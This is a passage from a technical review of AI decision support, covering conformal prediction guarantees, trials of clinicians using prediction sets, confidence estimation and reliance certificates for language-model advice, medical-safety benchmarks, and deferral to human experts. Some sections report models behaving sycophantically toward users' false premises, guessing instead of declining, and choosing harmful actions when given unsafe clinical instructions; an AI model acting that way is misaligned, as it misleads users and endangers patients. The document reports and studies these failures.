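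The approach so far assumes that the state is fixed before anyone acts. This holds for an infection but not for a patient's response to a dose given for sepsis. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) extends max-min to such responses by giving each action its own set of possible outcomes. Coverage is then harder to guarantee because of the optimizer's curse. If three actions each have a set that misses 10% of the time, and the system picks the action whose set looks best, the chosen set could miss up to 30% of the time. Building the sets also requires estimating what each action would lead to, and those estimates are subject to confounding.

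### A guarantee for each action

An average guarantee can also hide a dangerous recommendation. Suppose a system with a 95% guarantee makes 1,000 recommendations, 900 for the standard drug and 100 for the strong one. A recommendation fails when the result falls below its certificate.

| Recommendation | Number | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard drug | 900 | 18 | 2% |
| Strong drug | 100 | 32 | 32% |
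| All | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |

The system meets its guarantee exactly, yet a doctor who sees "strong drug, 95% guaranteed" faces a failure rate of almost one in three. Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, require the certificate to hold separately for every action a:

P(u(a(X), Y) ≥ ν(X) | a(X) = a) ≥ 1 − α.

This resembles decision calibration, which checks forecasts within the groups that receive the same action, but it concerns low results instead of averages.

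This is difficult because the groups depend on the sets. If the hospital adds "resistant" to the set of a patient due to get the standard drug, the max-min action becomes the strong drug. The patient then moves from one group to the other, which may change both groups' failure rates. Methods that guarantee coverage for groups fixed in advance, such as patients over 65, don't have this problem.

Because of the same feedback, only half of the earlier equivalence still holds. Sets with the right coverage for each action still yield a policy with valid certificates, but the best policy may not correspond to any such sets. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a safe default action and a specialised one that works very well for a few easy cases and badly for the rest. A policy without this restriction can reserve the specialised action for the easy cases. With prediction sets, the max-min rule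 determines which patients get it, and borderline patients may force larger sets or a return to the default. The method can therefore be more cautious than necessary.

Their algorithm, AC-RAC, gives each action its own weight on coverage. It works out the sets and actions for the held-out patients, raises the weight for any action whose coverage is too low, lowers it where coverage is too high, and then recomputes the sets and actions. Zhu and colleagues prove that coverage for each action is at least 1 − α. Under some further conditions, it exceeds that by no more than the number of actions divided by (n + 1) × P(a), where n is the number of held-out patients and P(a) is how often the system recommends the action. With three actions and 999 held-out patients, the limit is 3 percentage points for a drug recommended to one patient in ten and 30 points for a drug recommended to one in a hundred.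 Coverage can never exceed a 95% target by more than 5 points, so a 30-point limit has no effect, and the system may be far too cautious about rare treatments.

On the X-rays, with α at 5%, Zhu and colleagues compared the two algorithms.

| Result | RAC | AC-RAC |
|---|---|---|
| Critical errors | 3.99% | 0.35% |
| Average set size, out of 4 states | 3.252 | 3.373 |
| Recommended no action | 30.94% | 4.87% |
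| Recommended antibiotics | 0.68% | 1.11% |
| Recommended quarantine | 0% | 2.72% |
| Recommended more tests | 68.38% | 91.31% |

AC-RAC's recommendations suggest that the improvement comes from excessive caution, although Zhu and colleagues argue from the small rise in set size that it doesn't. AC-RAC sent 91% of patients for more tests, which is the max-min choice whenever a set contains all four states. Most of the extra tests went to people whom RAC would have left alone. That may be right for a dangerous disease, but a hospital would have to pay for the tests.

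In a separate check, coverage for one rare action was also below the 95% target, at 92.7%, though this was better than RAC's 87.1%. The shortfall may arise because the theorem assumes exact prices, while the algorithm finds them by gradual adjustment. On the film ratings, AC-RAC kept average utility within 5% of RAC's and made far fewer bad recommendations.

### People deciding with prediction sets

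So far a computer has applied max-min to the set, but a doctor may see only the set and have to decide what to do. Hullman and colleagues object that the set doesn't determine a single best choice for someone who wants the best average result. Unlike a calibrated forecast, it doesn't indicate which of its states are more likely.

On the ward, this could leave a patient worse off. A doctor shown the three-state set might treat the states as equally likely, which is one of the strategies Hullman and colleagues describe. The strong drug would then average 78.3 and the standard drug 71.7, so the doctor would choose the strong drug. With the actual probabilities, that choice loses 10.5 points. Wang and Dobriban's rule doesn't fully answer the objection, because it assumes the least favourable probabilities that the coverage allows. A hospital with well-calibrated probabilities would discard information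 by showing doctors only the set.

People may use prediction sets in less formal ways. Hullman and colleagues cite interviews in which clinicians described using them to rule out conditions that would make a treatment dangerous. Others may check whether their own first answer is in the set, or use the set to decide what to look for. The coverage guarantee also doesn't account for information that doctors have and the model lacks.

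*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 450 people. Participants identified objects in photographs shown for about a fifth of a second, emotions in online comments, or types of names in sentences. They worked with no help, with the model's top three answers, or with a conformal set that had the same coverage as the top three. Accuracy was highest with conformal sets in all three tasks. For emotions, it was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with the top three. Conformal sets didn't consistently make people faster.

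Participants chose an answer from the conformal set about as often as its stated coverage, for example 92% of the time when coverage was 92%. That looks like well-calibrated reliance, but it doesn't show that they chose answers outside the set when the correct answer wasn't in it. The benefit was largest when the set contained a single answer, so some of it may come from just showing people the model's answer when the model is confident. In two of the three tasks, the model's top answer alone was more accurate than people with any kind of help.

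*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) reports a harder test, in which 600 people labeled images by choosing from about 1,000 labels. Some saw prediction sets, while others saw the model's top answer or top ten answers with probabilities. On ordinary images, people with prediction sets did no better than these other groups, and sometimes worse. Sets had an advantage on images the researchers had distorted with blur, snow or frost, especially when the sets were small. Difficult images could produce sets too long to be much help in choosing. Of 25,000 undistorted images, 1,179 had sets of more than 100 labels.

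Long prediction sets are a problem for experts too. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared sets with the labels several experts gave the same images. The sets reliably contained the true class but often added classes the experts considered unlikely.

Another way to use a set is to forbid answers outside it. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023) collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people who sorted images into 16 categories. People did better when they had to choose from the set than when they could also pick "Other". They were also more accurate with smaller sets, provided the set contained the right answer and the image wasn't too easy.

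Restricting people to the options in a prediction set harms those who would have chosen the right answer alone when the set leaves it out. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) introduces a system that keeps the frequency of this harm below a limit chosen by the user. The paper reports that limiting the harm reduces accuracy somewhat. I expect the restriction to be harder to defend on a hospital ward than in image labelling, because a doctor may know about a patient's recent travel when the model doesn't.

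These experiments tested whether prediction sets help people identify something. None asked people to weigh utilities or choose a treatment, so they don't show whether a certificate helps people decide what to do.

### When the patients change

Exchangeability fails when new patients come from a different population than the held-out ones. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves a limit on how much such a difference can weaken the guarantee of its own conformal method, and the same reasoning applies to prediction sets. If the two populations differ by at most ρ in total variation, meaning that no event's probability differs by more than ρ between them, coverage is at least 1 − α − ρ.

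Suppose an outbreak raises the share of resistant infections on the ward from 10% to 25%, and the other two states shrink in proportion. If patients in each state look the same as before, ρ is 15 points and a 90% guarantee falls to 75%. If a system gave everyone the two-state set, that set would contain the true state for exactly 75% of patients. The limit is of little use during the outbreak because the hospital wouldn't yet know ρ.

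The advice can also cause the change. If the system persuades doctors to use the strong drug less, resistance may become rarer over the following years, and the old threshold will no longer fit. In intensive care, a recommended dose alters the patient's condition within hours. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that most conformal methods for decisions assume that using the system doesn't affect the cases it will see later. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) addresses a case where this assumption fails. When automated controllers update their safety margins, their behaviour changes, and so may the errors that the margins have to cover. The method corrects for this shift using a technique adapted from work on adversarial changes to data.

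Online versions of conformal prediction adjust the threshold as results arrive, making the sets larger after misses and smaller after a run of successes. They can adapt to a gradual change without anyone measuring it first. But culture results take two days on the ward, so by the time a miss triggers a correction, a patient with a resistant infection may already have spent two days on the wrong drug.

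## Testing recommendations made by language models

Calibration tests and prediction sets both need past cases with known answers, which often don't exist for the personal and business questions people ask chatbots. The language model behind a chatbot also has no utility table or fixed risk rule that anyone can inspect. A hospital can change one number in the ward's table and see whether the advice changes. If a chatbot user asks for the model's utilities, the model can produce a table, but the recommendation may not have come from it. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (Vardi and Sedoc, 2026) cites research showing that models' explanations may not reflect what drove their answers. A developer can avoid part of this problem by having the model supply only probabilities and utilities and using ordinary software to apply the risk rule.

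Confidence in a recommendation is also ambiguous. On the ward, the standard drug has the highest expected utility, but it turns out to be the best action only for the 40% of patients with an ordinary infection. Watching is best for patients with no infection, and the strong drug is best for those with a resistant one. A model that recommends the standard drug could correctly report 40% confidence that the drug will turn out best, or 99% confidence that it is the right choice given what the doctor knows now. A user who sees only the number can't tell which is meant.

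### Four ways to get a confidence

The simplest method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. This works with any chatbot, but Vardi and Sedoc note that models are often overconfident and that the quality of the number varies with the model, the task and how the question is asked.

Developers can also use token probabilities. A language model writes in short pieces of text called tokens and calculates a probability for each possible next token. If the model has to answer "A" or "B", the developer can read off the probability of each letter. This needs no extra queries, but companies don't always release the probabilities, and a recommendation several paragraphs long has no single token that stands for the advice. According to earlier work that Vardi and Sedoc cite, a stated confidence number may be better calibrated than token probabilities on questions with known answers.

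Another method is to ask the same question several times and count how often the recommendation stays the same. If eight of ten answers recommend the standard drug, agreement is 80%. Ten answers take ten times as much computing as one. Agreement also measures only how stable the recommendation is, not whether it is correct, since a model that has learned a false fact may repeat it in all ten answers.

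A separately trained estimator is a second model that learns to predict when the first one is right. It can detect weaknesses that the first model's stated confidence does not reflect, such as a topic the first model usually gets wrong. But the estimator must learn from questions with known answers, so its predictions may not be accurate for questions about careers or suppliers.

A model's stated confidence can differ sharply from how consistently it gives the same recommendation. Vardi and Sedoc asked models whether it is better for a musician to sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat one. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5.4 mini reported 100% confidence but changed their recommendations when the researchers repeated or reworded the question. Claude Haiku 4.5 reported only 45% confidence about whether Spanish or Russian is more useful to learn, yet gave the same recommendation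 in every test.

### How often models guess

A model can also say that it doesn't know, which is a simple form of withholding. *AA-Omniscience*, a test run by the independent firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often models guess instead. It has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as health, law and business, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. A wrong answer loses as many points as a correct one gains, and declining to answer scores zero. The "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined. The 2025 figures in the table come from The Decoder, and Artificial Analysis reported the others in October and November 2026.

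| Model | Tested | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 88% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 81% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October 2026 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 2026 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 4% |

The fall in the rate for Google's Gemini models within a year suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce guessing.

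A model's hallucination rate can be much higher than the share of its answers that are wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly and had an overall score of 46, so it must have answered about 22% wrongly and declined about 10%. That makes its hallucination rate about 69%, though only about 24% of the answers it gave were wrong. By the same arithmetic, about 7% of the answers given by Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored 54, were wrong. It declined more than a third of the questions, so its users get fewer answers as well as fewer wrong ones. All these questions test factual recall, and a model that declines to answer when it lacks a fact may still give advice when it lacks a good basis for it.

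### The reliance certificate

Vardi and Sedoc propose a way to test a recommendation when there is no correct answer to compare it with. They ask how far the situation can change before the recommendation stops holding, and call this scope its "epistemic warrant". Nobody can observe the warrant directly, so they estimate it from how the model responds to different versions of the question, which produces a "reliance certificate".

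The certificate has four tiers of tests, numbered 0 to 3. Suppose a small furniture company asks whether to sell through its own website or a large online marketplace, and the model recommends the marketplace. The table shows one invented test from each tier.

| Tier | Version of the question | Answer | Category if the advice reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: repeat | The same question, ten more times | Marketplace every time | No Warrant |
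| 1: reword | "Which would be the worse choice?" | Own website, so no reversal | No Warrant |
| 2: narrow | The company builds each piece to order | Own website, a reversal | Conditional Warrant |
| 3: broaden or shift | The company makes lamps | Marketplace | Basic Warrant |

The lowest tier with a reversal determines the category, and a recommendation with no reversals gets Strong Warrant. The furniture advice gets Conditional Warrant because it changed at Tier 2. This is more useful than a confidence of 70%, because the owner learns that the answer depends on whether the company builds to order. A reversal at Tier 3 would be a reason for other companies not to copy the advice, but it wouldn't weaken the advice for this one.

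In the main study, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the new versions of each question, on average 4.2 at Tier 1 and eight each at Tiers 2 and 3, so a certificate took about 30 queries besides the original one. That is a small number for a business decision, but the rule is strict. A model that gives its preferred answer 95% of the time has only a 60% chance of repeating it in all ten Tier 0 queries, so a fairly stable recommendation would get No Warrant 40% of the time. Vardi and Sedoc also record the number of reversals at each tier, and a user should look at those as well as the category.

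The study tested seven models on 100 questions about everyday and professional choices, drawn from 22 topics. It also collected 20 to 22 human answers to each question, on the assumption that people should agree more when a recommendation holds more widely. The last column of the table gives the rank correlation between each model's categories and human agreement, where 1 is a perfect match in order and 0 is no relationship.

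| Model | No Warrant | Conditional | Basic | Strong | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 26 | 13 | 36 | 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 25 | 14 | 31 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39 | 17 | 12 | 32 | 0.59 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43 | 20 | 11 | 26 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 47 | 17 | 9 | 27 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 78 | 8 | 5 | 9 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81 | 3 | 1 | 15 | 0.15 |

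Even the most stable model, GPT-5.6 Sol, changed its recommendation on a quarter of the questions when the researchers repeated or reworded them. Some of those choices may be so close that neither option is clearly better, in which case the instability is informative. For five of the seven models, the certificate significantly improved the prediction of human agreement compared with the model's stated confidence alone. Rewording added the most information. Tier 3 did not significantly improve the prediction for any model, so the distinction between Basic and Strong Warrant has the least support, though few recommendations were Basic, which made an effect hard to detect.

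People can disagree, though, even when a question has a clear answer. Twenty-two people split 14 to 8 on whether coal or solar power has the greater environmental impact for the same amount of energy, while all seven models gave stable answers. The certificate matches human opinion poorly here, but this isn't an error in the certificate, because coal is clearly worse.

A second set of 40 questions provides a stronger test. Subject experts wrote half, and the researchers wrote the other half, which other experts reviewed. The questions came in ten groups of four, with one question meant for each category. For all six models tested, the average category never fell as the intended one rose, and the trend was statistically significant for five. Exact matches ranged from 30% for GPT-4.1 nano to 60% for GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with about 25% expected by chance. So the categories are informative on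 average but often wrong for a particular recommendation. GPT-5.6 Sol tended to place questions meant for the Conditional category too high, which could lead a user to overlook an important exception.

The experts had also chosen a preferred answer to 30 of these questions. Whenever a model's recommendation on one of them was rated above No Warrant, it matched the experts' choice. That is encouraging, but experts could settle on an answer to these questions in advance. The certificate is better at finding weak advice than at confirming good advice, because advice on a disputed or fast-changing matter can be consistent and still wrong. Suppose the marketplace doubled its commission after the model's training, and the furniture company would now lose money on every sale there. The model could still recommend the marketplace in all 30 versions and earn Strong Warrant. Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge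 that a "stubborn" model could earn this rating for every recommendation, and suggest checking for such models before deployment.

### NOHARM

Experts can often judge a medical recommendation even when nobody knows how the patient would have fared without it. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) uses such judgments to test medical advice on real consultations, in which primary care doctors at Stanford had written to specialists about their patients. A fully revised version came out in July 2026, according to *Independent benchmark* (2026) by AMBOSS, which sells one of the tools tested.

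The revised test has 100 cases in ten specialties. Doctors altered details so that nobody could identify the patients, but left in many of the gaps and distracting details found in real cases. Eight language models proposed good and bad actions for each case, and the researchers merged duplicates, leaving 4,249 options. Three doctors, at least two of them specialists, independently rated every option from 1 to 9. A high rating meant that omitting the action could harm the patient, and a low one meant that taking it could. An error counted as severe only if all three doctors agreed.

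In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised a slower infusion with drugs to prevent another reaction, which the researchers present as an example of a weaker response.

The main analysis covers 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that search medical literature before answering. The share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. These harms were only potential, because no patient was treated on the written advice. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Doing nothing would have been potentially severe in 37% of cases, so even the worst model was safer than doing nothing. But if about 80% of that model's severe errors were also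 omissions, it left out something essential in roughly half of the cases where doing nothing would have been potentially severe.

A reader can easily miss an omission, because an incomplete plan may contain nothing wrong. But some omissions may be artefacts of the scoring. An AI grader compared each answer with the list of options, and often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling or follow-up, which may not have seemed part of the question. A prompt asking for a complete plan improved the general-purpose models' scores but lowered those of the clinical tools. Still, the grader agreed with doctors (kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement) about as well as doctors agreed with one another (0.78).

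The overall score combines how many of the needed actions a model recommended with how many of its recommendations were appropriate. A severe error weighs 24 times as much as a mild one and three times as much as a moderate one. Wu and colleagues chose these weights because they gave a stable ranking of models, not because anyone had judged severe errors to be that much worse. The raters also ignored costs and harm to the health system. In the ward example, they would have left out the part of the strong drug's penalty that accounts for the risk of resistant bacteria to future patients. A model that recommended strong antibiotics too freely could therefore score better on such a test than a hospital would want.

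The clinical tools as a group outscored the best general-purpose models. AMBOSS reports that its tool had the 2.9% rate and advertises it as ranking first, but Wu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in severe-error rates among the four clinical tools.

For each case, a language model also proposed 20 changes, such as adding a past illness, and specialists picked ten that should not affect the advice. Every model did worse on the cases with these changes, a test that resembles the certificate's Tier 1. Part of the decline is probably chance, because the researchers plotted each model's worst score across the variants, which can fall but never rise as variants are added.

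A second model's review may catch errors that one model makes consistently. Scores averaged 2.6 percentage points higher when a different model reviewed and revised the answer than when the model reviewed its own. Which model reviewed last mattered more, and some combinations did worse than a single model. For the furniture company, a model from another company could expose a mistake that repeated questions to the first model would miss, unless both had been trained on the same outdated commission.

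Wu and colleagues tested the models through May and June 2026. *Doximity Outranks Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI Safety* (Phull, 2026) names GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 among them. Cortico, a company, included newer models in its own 900-case safety test, *MedSafe-Dx v0.3*. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at 73.5, but its score was not clearly higher than those of the next four models, which included Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The scores use a different scale, so they don't show whether omissions have become rarer. Cortico also found that the test's earlier answer key disagreed with a reference standard on 37 of 142 cases, which is a reason not to rely on small differences in such rankings.

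### The trial with 101 physicians

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised trial in April 2026 to test whether a model improves doctors' plans. The 101 participants were American generalists, mostly in internal, family or emergency medicine. Each wrote plans for six of the NOHARM cases. For two cases they could use only ordinary references and internet searches, for two they had a chat window with GPT-5.4, and for two they could use anything they liked, including AI. The order varied between doctors, and the same grader scored all 606 plans.

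In both conditions, plans scored significantly higher when doctors had access to AI. Wu and colleagues describe the gains as modest, and the assisted doctors still scored below leading models working alone. Not every doctor used the AI provided, and only 72 sent GPT-5.4 any messages, averaging 1.8 per case. Scores differed more between plans written with and without using AI, but that comparison wasn't randomised. Doctors who chose to use AI may have been more thorough anyway, or may have used it on different kinds of cases.

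Doctors often left out good recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the plans they actually wrote and GPT-5.4 as they had used it. This shows that the doctors and the model missed different things. It doesn't mean that doctors should accept every recommendation, because the raters ignored costs and unnecessary tests lowered the score only slightly. Doctors may also have left out some recommendations for good reasons that the rubric didn't recognise. The trial measured the quality of written plans for outpatients, so it provides no direct evidence about patients' health or decisions on a hospital ward.

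### Advice that follows the user's mistakes

A language model's recommendation can also be wrong because the user's question contains a mistake. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of answers, and people often prefer answers that agree with them. As a result, models tend to go along with the user, which is called sycophancy. Suppose the furniture company's owner asks how to move all sales to the marketplace "since it charges no commission", when it charges 15%. A sycophantic model would write the plan without correcting the claim.

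The reliance certificate could miss bad advice that rests on a false claim in the question. Rewording the question or narrowing the situation would normally leave the claim in place, so the model could give the same bad advice each time. A broader version of the question might drop the claim and reverse the advice, but the certificate would record this as a limit on how widely the advice applies. A better test is to ask the question with and without the claim and check whether the model corrects it.

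*Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026) tested how models respond to flawed instructions from managers. It used 30 business scenarios, from day-to-day operations to long-term strategy, and four models from 2025: Claude 4.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek 3.2 Chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. Some models challenged the flawed assumptions, while others tended to comply. The set of scenarios is small and newer models have since replaced these four, so the study is better evidence that models differ than a guide to choosing one.

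The same researchers tested whether clarifying vague questions improves the advice. A manager might ask for a plan to get a launch "ready for the target" without describing the target. The model first listed the ambiguities in a question, a human expert resolved them, and the model then made its recommendation. The advice improved for all three levels of decision, most of all in how well it met the stated constraints, perhaps partly because a clarified question states its constraints more plainly. Clarification doesn't protect against sycophancy, since a manager can state a false assumption clearly. Ozturk Birim and colleagues therefore include a separate stage in which a person checks the advice for flawed assumptions.

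Language models can also choose harmful actions when given unsafe medical instructions. Market Business News' *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* reports an experiment led by Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, and published in September 2026. Researchers gave unsafe instructions to 20 models with publicly available weights in 601 prepared cases and had them choose from a list of safe and harmful actions. The models chose a harmful action 16.6% of the time. A brief reminder to verify the request or refer it to someone else when it conflicted with safety lowered the rate to 10.1%, and 19 of the 20 models improved.

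The researchers also ran the same cases ten times under the same conditions. In 80.4% of these groups of ten runs, all the answers were of the same type, but some of the other groups included both safe and harmful choices. A hospital that tests each case only once could therefore approve a model that sometimes follows an unsafe instruction it rejected in the test.

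## Deciding when to recommend, withhold or refer

Tests can show how often a system's advice is wrong, but a hospital still has to decide which patients the system should advise on. Suppose a junior doctor follows whatever the system recommends. A right recommendation costs nothing and a wrong one costs 100. Referring the patient to a senior doctor costs 13 in all: 8 for time and delay, and 5 because seniors are wrong in about 5% of such cases. If the recommendation has a probability p of being right, the system should give it only when

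100 × (1 − p) < 13,

which means when p exceeds 87%.

Under Chow's rule, a system withholds its answer when the probability that it is correct falls below a threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule doesn't require an exact probability. The system only has to determine which side of the threshold a case is on, so 90% and 97% lead to the same decision if both are above it.

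Chow's rule fails when the system overstates its confidence. If the system reports 90% confidence for patients whose recommendations are right only 80% of the time, it gives advice with an expected cost of 20 when a referral would have cost 13. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, warns against applying the rule to confidence scores estimated from data. A hospital can instead try several cut-offs on past cases and keep the one with the lowest total cost.

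With a utility table, the system can compare options without classing advice as right or wrong. In the infection example, even a senior who could immediately identify every infection would gain only 10.5 points over the standard drug. If the senior's time and the delay outweigh that gain, the system should recommend the standard drug.

### Selective prediction and learning to defer

In selective prediction, a system answers only when it is confident enough. The table shows what this might achieve on 1,000 invented cases. The system starts by advising on all of them, then withholds more and more advice, beginning with what it is least confident about.

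| Cases advised on | Wrong advice | Error rate | Referrals | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 96 | 9.6% | 0 | 9,600 |
| 900 | 56 | 6.2% | 100 | 6,900 |
| 700 | 26 | 3.7% | 300 | 6,500 |
| 500 | 10 | 2.0% | 500 | 7,500 |

The error rate keeps falling as the system withholds more recommendations, but the total cost is lowest when it gives advice in 700 cases. Reducing that number to 500 means referring another 200 patients, for whom the advice was wrong only 8% of the time. Each of these referrals costs the hospital 13 and avoids an expected cost of only 8.

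The quality of this trade-off depends on how well the confidence scores rank the cases. A perfect ranking would put all 96 errors last, so the system could advise on the other 904 patients without a mistake. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) examines the gap between real systems and this ideal. Part of the gap is unavoidable because some outcomes are unpredictable. Recalibration helps the hospital put the threshold in the right place, but it does little to close the rest of the gap because the usual methods change the scores while keeping the cases in almost the same order. Combining several different models closes more of the gap.

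Chow's rule applies the same referral penalty to every patient. Learning to defer also accounts for how likely the human is to be right on each case, which *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) identifies as its main difference from ordinary withholding. If h is the senior's chance of being right, a referral has an expected loss of 100 × (1 − h) + 8, so the system should refer only when h exceeds p, its own chance of being right, by more than 8 percentage points.

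Suppose the system is 80% likely to be right, so its advice has an expected loss of 20. If the senior is 95% likely to be right, a referral has an expected loss of 13, and the system should refer. If the patient has a rare infection that the senior gets right only 75% of the time, the expected loss from a referral rises to 33, and the system should give its advice even though its confidence is below the 87% threshold from the first case.

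*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) reports that sound training methods exist for deferring to one expert and to several. These methods need records of how experts decided in similar cases. A hospital that refers only difficult patients will gradually stop collecting such records for the easy ones, so its estimates of h may go out of date.

### The burden of referrals

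Senior reviewers have limited time, and each referral can make the next one slower or less accurate. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) models referrals as a queue in which sending too many cases causes delay, but it assumes that human reviewers never make mistakes. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) instead models a reviewer whose accuracy first rises with practice and then falls with fatigue, so the system has to account for how each referral will affect later cases.

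In the table, suppose that 300 referrals would tire the seniors enough to raise the cost of each referral from 13 to 16. The total cost of referring 300 patients and advising on the other 700 would then be 7,400. The hospital would do better to refer only the 100 patients whose cases are least certain, for a total of 6,900.

Referral costs also change from hour to hour. If the seniors are busy and a referral costs 25, the threshold falls to 75%, and a system with calibrated probabilities can apply it without retraining. Adjusting is harder when the seniors' answers depend on what the system shows them. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to predict the results of each combination of referring, displaying advice and merging the human and AI judgements. Software then picks the best combination for the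 current cost. In three tests, one using records of radiologists working with AI, this approach matched or outperformed the methods it was compared with.

### What doctors do when the system withholds advice

Simulations of withholding advice usually assume that doctors who get none decide as they would without the system. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians who treat acute respiratory failure. The common causes of this condition are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, and a patient can have more than one.

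Each clinician treated three written cases without AI and then six with it. About half saw all of the AI's predictions. For the others, the researchers withheld every wrong prediction and a few right ones, and showed a message that the model "defers to you". The table covers only the conditions for which the system would have withheld its prediction.

| Result | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
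|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated a condition that was absent | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Left a condition untreated | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the wrong predictions prevented the increase in unnecessary treatment but not the increase in missed treatment. Clinicians may have taken a missing prediction to mean that the patient didn't have the condition, although they had all confirmed beforehand that it didn't mean that. The increase in missed treatment was statistically significant, but the overall fall in accuracy from 62% to 55% was not. The cases without AI always came first, so fatigue may explain some of the difference. In an exploratory comparison, missed treatment rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by 2 points among those who had.

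A hospital should therefore measure the expected loss from a referral by testing doctors who know that the system has withheld its advice. If knowing this raised the senior doctors' error rate from 5% to 10%, the expected loss from a referral would rise to 18, and the threshold would fall from 87% to 82%.

### Responding to the two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty call for different responses. When the uncertainty is aleatoric, the patient's chart doesn't settle which drug is best, so a senior doctor reading it will be just as unsure. The system can then compare the drugs and let the doctor and patient choose, perhaps based on side effects. When the uncertainty is epistemic, the model was trained on too few similar patients, so even a comparison of the drugs would rest on very little evidence. The system should then withhold a recommendation and refer the patient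 to someone who knows more about such cases.

Developers often separate the two by training several models and measuring uncertainty as entropy, which for a yes-or-no question ranges from 0 bits when the answer is certain to 1 bit at 50%. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the models' average forecast. The aleatoric part is the average of the models' own entropies, and the epistemic part is the difference between them. If two models both give a 50% chance of resistance, the total is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If one gives 0% and the other 100%, the average forecast and the total are the same, but the uncertainty is entirely epistemic.

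Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, object that researchers disagree about how to define the kinds of uncertainty they are trying to separate. Suppose only two models remain plausible, and one predicts a probability of 0% and the other 100%. Some researchers call the epistemic uncertainty maximal because the predictions are as far apart as possible, while others call it almost minimal because the data have ruled out every other model.

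The estimates are also hard to separate in practice. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024), the standard formulas gave strongly correlated values for the two kinds of uncertainty, and Kirchhof and colleagues report rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999 from that research. But a pair of estimators in the benchmark, each good at detecting one kind, had a correlation of only 0.15.

Part of the problem is mathematical. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows that a small group of confident models can't produce every combination of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Suppose four models give a 0% chance of resistance and a fifth gives 10%. The standard formula labels about two thirds of the uncertainty as aleatoric, although the only sign of uncertainty is the difference between the fifth model's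 estimate and the others. In the paper's image tests, the epistemic share fell to about 20% for the largest models. A large model could therefore misclassify a gap in its knowledge as uncertainty inherent in the case. Using more models reduces the problem but takes more computing.

Better training may help models separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) describes models in which one part learns to predict reducible errors and another learns where labels are ambiguous. This design substantially reduced the correlation between the two uncertainty estimates on five benchmarks without making the predictions worse. The training requires data on ambiguity, such as how often experts disagree, which a hospital may not have for its treatments.

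A hospital can also use simpler checks, such as counting the similar patients in the training data or having the system ask for missing facts. Kirchhof and colleagues point out that uncertainty that looks irreducible may disappear after a follow-up question. For example, asking a patient about recent travel might clarify the case faster than estimating epistemic uncertainty would.

### The Clinician's Veto survey

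In *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 136 American clinicians online about AI that prescribes drugs without a clinician approving each prescription. A pilot in Utah already allows this for some renewals. Three quarters of the respondents were physicians, and most of the others were nurse practitioners. The researchers sent the survey through email lists, and most respondents worked in a single university-associated hospital system. About their current jobs, 86% said they used AI.

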